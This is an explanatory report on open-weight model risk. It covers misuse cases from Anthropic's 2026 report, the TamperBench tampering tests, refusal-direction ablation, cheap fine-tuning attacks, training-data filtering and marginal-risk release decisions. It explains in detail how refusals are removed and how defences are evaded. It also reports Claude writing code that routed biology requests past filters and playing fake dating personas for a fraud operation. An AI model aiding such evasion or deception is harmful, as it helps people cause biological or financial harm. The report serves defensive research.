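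The attack gave outsiders a small part of a model's weights and a hint of its total size, but it did not let them compute gradients through the whole model, fine-tune it or run it. Earlier methods for copying entire networks worked only on much smaller and simpler ones. Carlini and colleagues warned that later work might extend their attack.

The researchers got OpenAI's approval before extracting the weights, deleted the data afterwards and told every provider they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. Unlike the dangers that worried Shevlane and Dafoe, this vulnerability could be patched, and the companies could do so on their own servers.

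### What Anthropic caught and missed

Misuse of a model is harder to fix, because the same request may come from an honest user. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, so they can't show what share of misuse the company catches.

In May 2026, a filter for dangerous biology blocked requests for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic investigated further and found a platform giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where it is not offered. The platform used a zero-data-retention service to hide the content of requests.

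Anthropic banned the accounts, and its partners helped take down the networks that disguised the traffic. The operator was back within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the developer had presented the task as a way to deal with excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit some of the chikungunya project's documents, which now described the changes to the virus as a loss of function. The filter stopped the original request, but the project continued despite the filter and the bans.

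In another case, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help. The work continued, but the filters limited how much the researcher gained.

Other projects passed the filters entirely. A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application, in about an hour, on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filter allowed it because the application concerned weakening a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two projects on toxins also went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were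 studying new compounds that might become medicines. Anthropic doesn't say that any of the scientists meant harm. It concludes that a filter can't determine a user's intent, and that providers need to verify users' identities and keep some record of what they do.

Fraud can be just as hard to see in a single conversation. A company in China used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps. In two weeks, these fake profiles talked to at least 25,000 users. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the conversations Anthropic sampled, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service. Investigators could recognise the deception only by looking at the operation as a whole.

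Account bans had similar limits. One group of criminals used a customer's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Providers can't rely on a customer's good reputation if someone else is using the account.

Anthropic also describes large campaigns to distil Claude into other models. It attributes the largest, which involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to the Chinese company Alibaba. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic soon moved to another pool. A successful distiller gets some of Claude's abilities, without Claude's safeguards, in a model whose weights it controls. If it publishes those weights, everyone else gets them too.

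Anthropic responded by having Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the answers less useful for training, and by requiring some suspicious users to prove their identity. Its account suggests that stronger safeguards can work. Z.ai, which develops the open-weight GLM models, tried to collect examples of hacking from Claude Fable, but gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker.

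Attackers can also move to a model that has no provider watching it. A military researcher in China used Claude to write software for choosing which air defences to attack, and connected it to a model running on a private network. Anthropic banned the researcher's accounts but had no control over the private model.

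## Removing safeguards by changing the model: a test of 21 open models

Someone with a private copy of a model can change it so that it stops refusing, and so doesn't have to trick it into answering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. For every model, at least one kind produced a version that answered most harmful requests in detail and kept at least 90% of the original model's score on a test of general ability.

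### Why trained refusals are easy to undo

Safety training comes after the training that gives a model its knowledge, and uses far less data. It teaches the model to decline certain requests but doesn't erase the knowledge needed to answer them. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which safety training changed how models represent refusal and left their knowledge in place. Someone who removes the refusals therefore doesn't have to teach the model chemistry or programming.

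Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples or fewer largely undid the safety training of both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Developers use thousands or millions of examples for that training. After fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with nearly any harmful request, including requests unlike those in the examples.

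One reason safeguards can be removed is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that even a model without safety training usually gives a safe answer if researchers make it start with words such as "I cannot". A developer can therefore make a model look safe by raising the probability of a few opening words, and an attacker can undo this by lowering that probability.

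This reversal is quick because fine-tuning changes the weights most in response to words the model gave a low probability. Fine-tuning reduces the error −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave a word, and each word changes the weights by an amount roughly proportional to 1 − *p*. Suppose a safety-trained model gives a compliant opening a probability of 0.001, but once an answer is under way it predicts each further word with a probability of 0.9. The opening then changes the weights about ten times as much as any later word.

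Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal also depends on a small part of the model's internal state. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each, they erased the refusal direction, the average difference between internal states for harmful and harmless requests. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then refused far fewer. When they strengthened the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests, such as one to list the health benefits of yoga.

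The researchers could turn refusal both off and on, which is good evidence that the direction controls refusal and doesn't merely accompany it. They could also remove refusal permanently by editing the weights, without harmful examples or further training and with little effect on the model's other abilities. The finding may also explain why Qi and colleagues' ten examples had such a broad effect. If refusals on many subjects depend on the same internal signal, weakening it for a few requests weakens it for the rest.

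Later research has complicated this account. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds and refusing because the model lacks an ability, and found that they correspond to different directions. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that several partly overlapping sets of components in a model can each produce refusals. But other studies reviewed in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* found that very few components account for most of the effect on safety behaviour. In one study, 5% of a model's neurons accounted for over 90% of it.

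*Minionese* (2026) reports that a model's internal state may still register a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped the model from refusing it. An attacker can therefore remove the refusals without damaging the model's understanding of the request.

Defenders can use the same knowledge. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a repair for companies whose own fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals. They would copy the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights. This helps companies that want to restore refusals, but it doesn't stop attackers who want to remove them.

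### How the researchers tested 21 models

The models in TamperBench had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights and came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Some were base models, which developers train only to continue text, and others were the assistants made from them. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist attacks.

Two of the nine kinds of tampering imitated cases where a developer accidentally weakens a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless text. Six trained the model on harmful material. The last left the weights unchanged and altered the model's internal representations while it ran.

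The effect of fine-tuning depends heavily on its settings, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence that a model is resistant. The researchers tried eight kinds of fine-tuning on each model, running 40 trials of each kind with different settings, or 6,720 trials in all. For the ninth kind, they used settings that had worked in earlier research instead of searching for new ones, because each run took seven to eight times the resources.

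An AI judge then read each model's answers to a set of harmful requests. It recorded whether the model refused and marked the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it was. The harmfulness score for an answer is

(1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8,

where *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and *s* and *c* are the two marks. A refusal scores 0, and a fully specific and convincing answer scores 1. After malicious tampering, the assistant version of Llama 3 8B refused 10% of requests on average, and its marks averaged 4.82 and 4.75. That gives a score of about 0.85.

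For each pairing, the researchers considered only trials in which the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A model that began with 59% of the answers right, for example, had to get at least 53% right afterwards. Of these trials, the researchers reported the one with the highest harmfulness score.

### Every model gave way

Each of the 21 models had a worst harmfulness score above 0.74. Since refusals score 0 and no answer can score above 1, each tampered model must have answered at least 74% of the harmful requests. Among the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90.

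These scores were measured after tampering, and some models had weaker safeguards than others to begin with. The assistant version of Mistral 7B already scored 0.64 before tampering.

An attacker wouldn't have needed to know which kind of tampering was most effective. That kind scored highest on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84 across all of them, but the other five kinds that used harmful material averaged between 0.76 and 0.82. Altering the internal representations of a running model raised harmfulness less in the models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

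Fine-tuning on harmless text also weakened refusals. The assistant version of Llama 3 8B averaged 0.35 afterward. This probably overstates the effect for an ordinary company, because the researchers picked the most harmful of 40 trials even when imitating an accident. Qi and colleagues had found the same effect in 2023 and gave the example of a company that fine-tunes a model to teach high school students and doesn't notice that it has become less safe.

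The researchers also ran a smaller test on two larger models, with 30 trials for each pairing. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3 32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.81, while Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 and Llama 3 8B scored 0.83. After the kind that had been most effective on the smaller models, Qwen3 32B scored 0.88, almost the same as Qwen3 8B. The test gave no sign that size protects a model. But the largest open-weight models of late 2026 have dozens of times as many weights as Llama 3 70B, and fine-tuning them takes far more expensive hardware.

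### Why the limit on lost ability matters

Tampering can damage a model as well as remove its refusals. When the researchers dropped the 10% limit and chose the most harmful trial, one kind of fine-tuning lowered Qwen3 8B's score on the ability test from 59% to 18%. The test offers ten choices per question, so guessing would score about 10%. The damaged model complied with harmful requests, but its advice would probably have been of little use.

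Counting only refusals would make this model look more dangerous than one that sometimes refuses but gives knowledgeable answers. Attackers want a model that complies and can also answer well, and the 10% limit on lost ability made the researchers look for one. Raising the limit to 20% increased the harmfulness scores further, especially for two of the smaller Qwen3 models, so attackers sometimes have to give up some ability to get more compliance.

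The limit works only if the test reflects the abilities an attacker would use. In a check on 48 pairings, when the main test score fell by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and one kind of coding usually fell by at least 10% too. Scores on a test of biology research skills did not follow this pattern. A tampered model that stayed within the limit might therefore have lost some of its skill in biology, one of the areas where people worry most about misuse.

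### Opposite patterns in Llama 3 and Qwen3

In Qwen3, base models were easier to misuse after tampering than the assistants made from them, as one might expect given that assistants have usually had safety training. The base version of Qwen3 4B averaged 0.84 after malicious tampering, and the assistant averaged 0.76. In Llama 3, the assistants scored higher than the base models, most clearly at 1 billion weights.

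The two parts of the score explain most of this. The table gives averages after malicious tampering.

| Model | Refusals, base version | Refusals, assistant | Specificity out of 5, base version | Specificity out of 5, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 9% | 15% | 4.76 | 4.60 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10% | 11% | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| Llama 3 1B | 20% | 12% | 4.33 | 4.71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10% | 10% | 4.78 | 4.82 |

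Tampered Qwen3 assistants refused a little more often than the base models and gave slightly vaguer answers. The Llama 3 8B assistant refused exactly as often as its base model but answered a little better. Its developer had trained it to follow instructions well, and that skill survived the tampering and made its harmful answers more useful. Only Qwen3's developer knows the details of that family's safety training, so the study can't show why the two families differ.

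Small models scored lower because they were less capable, not because they resisted better. The smallest Qwen3 base model scored 0.76 and the 8-billion-weight version 0.84. The two refused about equally often, but the small model's answers were less specific and less convincing.

### Models with added defences

Four of the five defended versions of Llama 3 8B were about as easy to tamper with as the original. The fifth was modestly better protected. After malicious tampering, it refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model, and its worst score was 0.12 lower. But the defence also made the model much weaker for honest users. Before any tampering, it reduced the model's score on the ability test from about 45% to 18%, or to 24% when the researchers gave credit for right answers in the wrong format.

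The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. When carefully adjusted, one defence cut the score of a deliberately weakened attack on Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but the full-strength attack still scored at least 0.82. Such defences may stop careless attackers. TamperBench didn't test models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data.

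### What a harmfulness score leaves out

The judge scored how specific and convincing the answers were but did not check whether they would work. A model can describe a dangerous procedure in convincing detail and still get an important step wrong. Such errors are most likely in small models, which contain less knowledge, and a model with 8 billion weights is small by 2026 standards.

The scores also depend on which AI judge marks the answers. When a different judge marked the same answers, the assistant version of Llama 3 8B averaged 0.76 instead of 0.85, and the best-defended version averaged 0.41. The main patterns held, including the contrast between Llama 3 and Qwen3, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the exact numbers.

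The search for the best settings also used the same kind of score as the final results, which probably makes the best trials look slightly better than they were. An attacker could run a similar search, but would need to tell which of 40 altered models gave the most useful answers, and a novice might not recognise a good answer.

TamperBench gives strong evidence that refusals alone won't prevent misuse of a model whose weights are public, but little evidence about how dangerous any of these 21 models is, because its score doesn't measure how much harm would follow. Someone who gets a good answer may lack the materials, money or skill to use it, or may be able to find the same information elsewhere. Researchers have to measure the danger separately, with tests of dangerous capabilities and of what people can do with a model's help.

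### Cost and skill compared with jailbreaking

Tampering with a model's weights has to succeed only once, while a jailbreak may need new work for every request. Arditi and colleagues compared the two on 159 harmful requests. A single change to the weights of Qwen 7B succeeded on 79% of the requests, while jailbreaks found by a separate gradient search for each request succeeded on 80%.

On Llama 2 7B, the same kind of change worked 23% of the time when the model ran with its developer's standing safety instructions and 80% of the time without them. Anyone who runs the model can leave those instructions out, which a user of a closed API usually can't do.

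In a more recent comparison, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude. Stronger attacks might also have done better, since attackers who adapt to a defence have broken most of the defences that researchers have tested. Still, the result shows that an attacker needs much less effort with a poorly protected open model.

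GLM-5.3 is also capable. In *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post about Anthropic's analysis, Vonk (2026) reports that the model built a complete attack on a known flaw in a browser component in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders, succeeded in 56. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, which is a second-hand figure but tiny compared with the cost of training such a model.

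Removing the safeguards from a smaller model costs almost nothing. An executive at an AI security company says in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the US broadcaster NPR, that this used to be a job for a senior data scientist, but that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. Software automates the process and can finish in a few minutes. People can also download a model whose safeguards someone else has already removed.

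### Tampering through a provider's fine-tuning service

Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals without access to its weights. They uploaded ten examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which charged less than $0.20 to train a private copy, so having the weights would not have made the attack cheaper.

A provider can check the examples that customers upload, but harmful ones can be hard to spot. The researchers wrote ten examples that contained nothing explicitly harmful but taught the model to put obedience first. The model fine-tuned on these also complied with almost any harmful request. Hossain and colleagues cite later research in which attackers hid a small share of harmful examples among ordinary ones. Even an honest customer's data may weaken a model's refusals, so a provider that blocked every malicious upload would still have to test the resulting models.

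The experiment tested the service as it was in 2023. Qi and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI before publication so that it could improve the service, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is now long out of date. But the underlying weakness has persisted in models that researchers can examine. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a growing body of work in which a few harmful examples disproportionately increase harmful answers.

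Even a weakly guarded service gives an attacker less than the weights do. OpenAI let Qi and colleagues adjust only one setting, the number of passes through the training examples. A customer who wanted to copy the TamperBench search would have to submit 40 training jobs that the provider could see, then send harmful requests to each altered model to find the best one. The provider can also mix safety examples into the training or repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model can do neither after release. An attacker with a private copy also has no reason to disguise the training data, so the malicious fine-tuning in TamperBench could use purely harmful material.

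### Modified models in circulation

People share modified models openly. In July 2026, the platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. NPR reported in May that the number carrying one of these labels had passed 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024.

These counts are of uploads, many of which are variants of the same few originals. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds were made from OpenAI's gpt-oss alone. Uploaders choose the labels themselves, and the changes don't always work completely. The uploader of one modified version of GLM-5.3 says it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. The counts also don't show how many people use the models.

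They do show that someone is likely to modify any important open model soon after its release. Within a week of the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, Stokel-Walker had found an uploader advertising an unrestricted version.

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or write malicious code. A model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for that, so it's unclear whether the policy covers most of these uploads. In early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had marketed for cyberattacks, but other models with similar descriptions stayed up. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed only that one.

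Removing a model from one site may just move it to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that when Civitai, another platform, banned image models made to imitate real people, users organised to download them before the deadline and put over 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed goes further.

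Evidence about how people use modified models is mostly anecdotal, because the models run on private computers. NPR reports that several people on the social network X said they had made pornography with them. In a chat room for supporters of Islamic State, someone claimed to have used one to research the explosives needed to destroy a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended software that removes safeguards to a user who wanted AI to make scam calls. None of these accounts shows that a modified model made a serious attack possible. Researchers have begun to study the use of these models more systematically. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which examines their use in cybercrime, describes a way to find unlabelled ones by tracing the models and training data they were made from.

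The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is a reasonable argument against expecting immediate disaster, but weaker evidence that nobody had misused the model, because a month is a short time and an attack planned on a private copy leaves the developer no records to search. Even for AI-assisted crime in general, Bengio and colleagues find that the harms are well documented but there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

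Some people have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse, such as security researchers who study attacks and police who may want to simulate a terrorist plot. The developer of one removal tool told NPR that a few large companies shouldn't decide what everyone else may ask, and that otherwise only the powerful would have unrestricted models. Arditi, whose research helped make refusals so easy to remove, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn."

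## Safeguards meant to survive release: filtering the training data

Tampering works so well because safety training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place. A developer might avoid this by never teaching the model that knowledge. In 2025 a team from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this by removing text related to biological weapons from the training data of several models. These models withstood over ten times as much harmful fine-tuning as models protected after training, but they could still use dangerous information that an attacker gave them.

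### Resisting changes, unlearning and never learning

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's refusals hard to remove. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe two versions. One, called TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses after each simulated attack. The other, SEAM, tries to make an attack ruin the model. If *g*ₕ and *g*ₒ are the gradients of the model's error on harmful and on ordinary text, a small fine-tuning step of size *η* on harmful text changes the error on ordinary text by about

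−*η* (*g*ₕ · *g*ₒ).

SEAM trains the model so the two gradients point in opposing directions. The product in brackets is then negative, so the error on ordinary text rises as the attack proceeds. If this works, the attacker ends up with a model that complies but isn't much use.

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. In one common method, the developer fine-tunes the model until text on a dangerous subject produces meaningless internal states, while text on other subjects produces nearly the same states as before. Circuit breaking is a similar method that trains the model to produce internal states for harmful text that differ from the original ones.

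Mistakes in filtering are expensive because filtering comes before training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a developer may discover a poor filter only at the end of a long training run and then have to start again.

### How the 2025 study filtered its data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter. They used a language model to list the key terms in 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological weapons, then searched all the training data for those terms. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of the terms to need further review. Words such as "pathogen" also appear in harmless text, so a small language model checked the remaining documents to determine which to remove. Because it checked so few documents, this stage used less than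 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For another, they skipped the second stage and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, about 8% of the main training data. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so a smaller amount of training data could not explain gaps in the filtered models' knowledge.

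The team measured dangerous knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

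The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of other subjects, common sense and reading comprehension. This is encouraging, but the models were not very capable, so filtering could do only limited damage. The researchers had stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half the questions on the standard biology test, and none of the models could compete with the best open models of their size.

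### What it took to undo the filter

The team attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of text about the filtered-out subjects, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted the attack far longer than models protected by circuit breaking.

A second experiment helps explain the difference. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology test stayed the same. The articles could hardly have taught a model about dangerous viruses, so the models with circuit breaking must have kept most of that knowledge all along.

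In absolute terms, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning isn't much. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of one such attack at about $50, if the attacker already has suitable text.

Getting that text may be the harder part. The developers of the biology test and its companion datasets spent over $200,000 on them, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and help from experts. This estimate is rough, since the $200,000 also paid for writing test questions. An attacker can remove refusals with only a few examples of a model complying, but undoing a filter requires text that covers the subject itself. A novice who wants a model's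 help because they don't know the subject would have trouble collecting that text. A skilled group or a state would have much less trouble.

### Information the attacker supplies

An attacker may not need to train a filtered model on the missing information if they can put the right document in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract with the question. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, and combining it with filtering gave better protection across the various attacks than either defence alone. But no combination of defences held up when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

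O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can find the paper can read it. This argument is reasonable when the answer is in one abstract, but weaker when a model can search for long periods, compare many papers and plan the next experiment. Human experts search their own fields better than novices do, and a model trained on a subject may have the same advantage over a filtered one. Casper and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this in large models.

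The provider of a closed model could filter its training data and then let only trusted scientists connect the model to a database of sensitive papers. An attacker with a private copy of the weights can connect the model to any source without the provider's permission.

The team also tried teaching its models falsehoods by having Claude rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and mixing the results into the last part of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

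### Why defences do worse in outside tests

Casper and colleagues report that papers proposing defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but that tests by other teams found the best defences added after training withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Part of this gap may come from the different units, since a step usually uses several examples, and 300 steps with 16 examples each would use 4,800. The units can't explain all of it, because *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples.

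A more important reason is that the developer of a defence chooses which attacks to test. Methods such as TAR also train the model against only a narrow range of attacks. If 5% of possible fine-tuning settings break a defence, a developer who tries five at random would have a 77% chance of finding no problem. An attacker who tries 40, as TamperBench did, would have an 87% chance of finding at least one that works.

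An attacker can also switch to tampering that involves no fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues tested this simpler kind of tampering on TAR and SEAM, which are built to withstand fine-tuning. The share of harmful requests the models answered rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, because the models still had the knowledge needed to answer them. The researchers counted a request as answered if any of many attempts succeeded, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

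Some defences also look durable because nobody has checked whether they harm the model's other abilities. According to Casper and colleagues, methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

The figure of 10,000 steps for filtering deserves the same suspicion, since it comes from the team that built the filter. Rathi and Radford (2026) provide a partial check in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical text, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Filtering was again a stronger defence than unlearning, but the margin depended on the filter. In the largest model, undoing the removal of whole documents took only about 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning. When they instead blanked out individual medical words and phrases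 within documents, undoing the filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning.

Estimates of recovery also depend on how researchers measure it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also filtered out medical documents, then counted how many tokens of medical papers a model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. A model with about one billion weights needed 0.1 million tokens, compared with 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. The two studies used different models and subjects, and Glarou and Jaggi looked for the settings that worked fastest. A model may also learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it can answer hard questions about medicine.

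### Larger models

Researchers have asked two things about larger models: how ignorant filtering leaves them, and how hard that ignorance is to undo.

The evidence is fairly consistent that filtering leaves a model ignorant of the removed subject. Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medical documents left their largest model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. The effect was weaker in smaller models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. They suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can learn from any text, while a larger one also learns facts found only in text on the subject.

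It is less clear that filters become harder to undo as models get larger. Glarou and Jaggi compared four defences at four model sizes. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers it took to undo each defence at each size.

| Defence | 113 million weights | 224 million | 521 million | 1,030 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
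| Removing individual words | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Removing documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Ordinary document filtering became no harder to undo as the models grew. The last row shows Glarou and Jaggi's own method. After every 50 steps of normal training, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents they had removed, which made the model worse at predicting them. At the largest size, this made the filter about 20 times harder to undo with little loss of general ability, although the model also became somewhat worse at biology. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training text.

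Maiwald and colleagues studied models that work with proteins instead of ordinary language, and found that undoing a filter costs more for larger models. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost abilities, and the computing for even the largest model cost less than $80. The data was no obstacle in this case, because most of it is public.

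None of these models is nearly as large as the best open-weight models. If Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion weights, it is over 400 times as large as the models in the 2025 study. Larger models also learn more from each document, so the documents a filter misses could matter more. Roland and colleagues left half their training data unlabelled, which caused the filter to miss much of the material. The model then learned the forbidden subjects about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 85% of the computing power.

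### Narrow knowledge and general skills

O'Brien and colleagues think that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as how a particular virus spreads, but not for tendencies such as writing insults, which require no special knowledge. Earlier studies found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate after safety training, possibly because the models had been trained on too little of it to recognise it.

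Programming is also hard to filter out, because a model that can find and repair flaws in software has most of the skills needed to exploit them, and few customers would want a model that can't program. Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity papers from a model's training data, but they measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could break into a computer. Filtering is therefore a poor way to limit the hacking ability of models such as GLM-5.3.

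Even in biology and chemistry, dangerous text is hard to separate from ordinary science. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. The model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, without a significant loss elsewhere. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because guessing scores 25%, so the model kept most of its advantage over guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. A stricter filter would have removed more, but they found that overly aggressive filtering mainly harmed the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

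### Filtering in practice

AISI, which took part in the 2025 study, considers control of the training data one of the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models. In 2025 it noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had all reported looking into filtering, but that the details and effectiveness of their methods were not public. Casper and colleagues still found comparisons difficult in 2026, because developers often don't say how much data they removed. They also cite a study that found a filter applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss ineffective.

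Evo 2, a model of genomes, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without many viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing genomes improved some of the abilities its developers had tried to prevent.

A developer that wants to sell a full model to trusted scientists and publish a safer one would normally have to train two. Roland and colleagues propose training one model with small added modules, arranging the training so that most of what the model learns about a subject such as virology ends up in one module. The developer can then delete that module before publishing the weights. In their tests, the remaining model had little more knowledge of the subject than one trained on filtered data, and it withstood a small fine-tuning attack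 about as well.

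## Deciding on release by added risk: the US report of 2024 and gpt-oss

Attackers can eventually undo or work around every safeguard that researchers have tested on open weights. A developer who publishes a model therefore has to decide whether it would be acceptable without them. Much of that decision concerns marginal risk, the risk the release adds to what already exists. In 2024 a US government agency relied on this measure when it advised against restricting open weights. In 2025 OpenAI used it to help decide whether to publish gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

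### How to estimate marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk. A researcher first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The researcher then establishes how much of this harm already happens without open models and how well existing defences cope with it. The last three steps are to estimate how much risk open models add, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions behind the estimate.

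Suppose scammers send a company 1,000 fraudulent emails a month and its filter stops 99% of them, so 10 get through. If an open model lets the scammers send 2,000, 20 get through, and the marginal risk is 10 emails a month. If the company can improve its filter to 99.5%, the number falls back to 10 and the marginal risk disappears. Showing that the model writes convincing scam emails is therefore only a small part of the calculation.

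Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded that these six studies alone could not show that open models had increased the risk to society, not that the studies were wrong.

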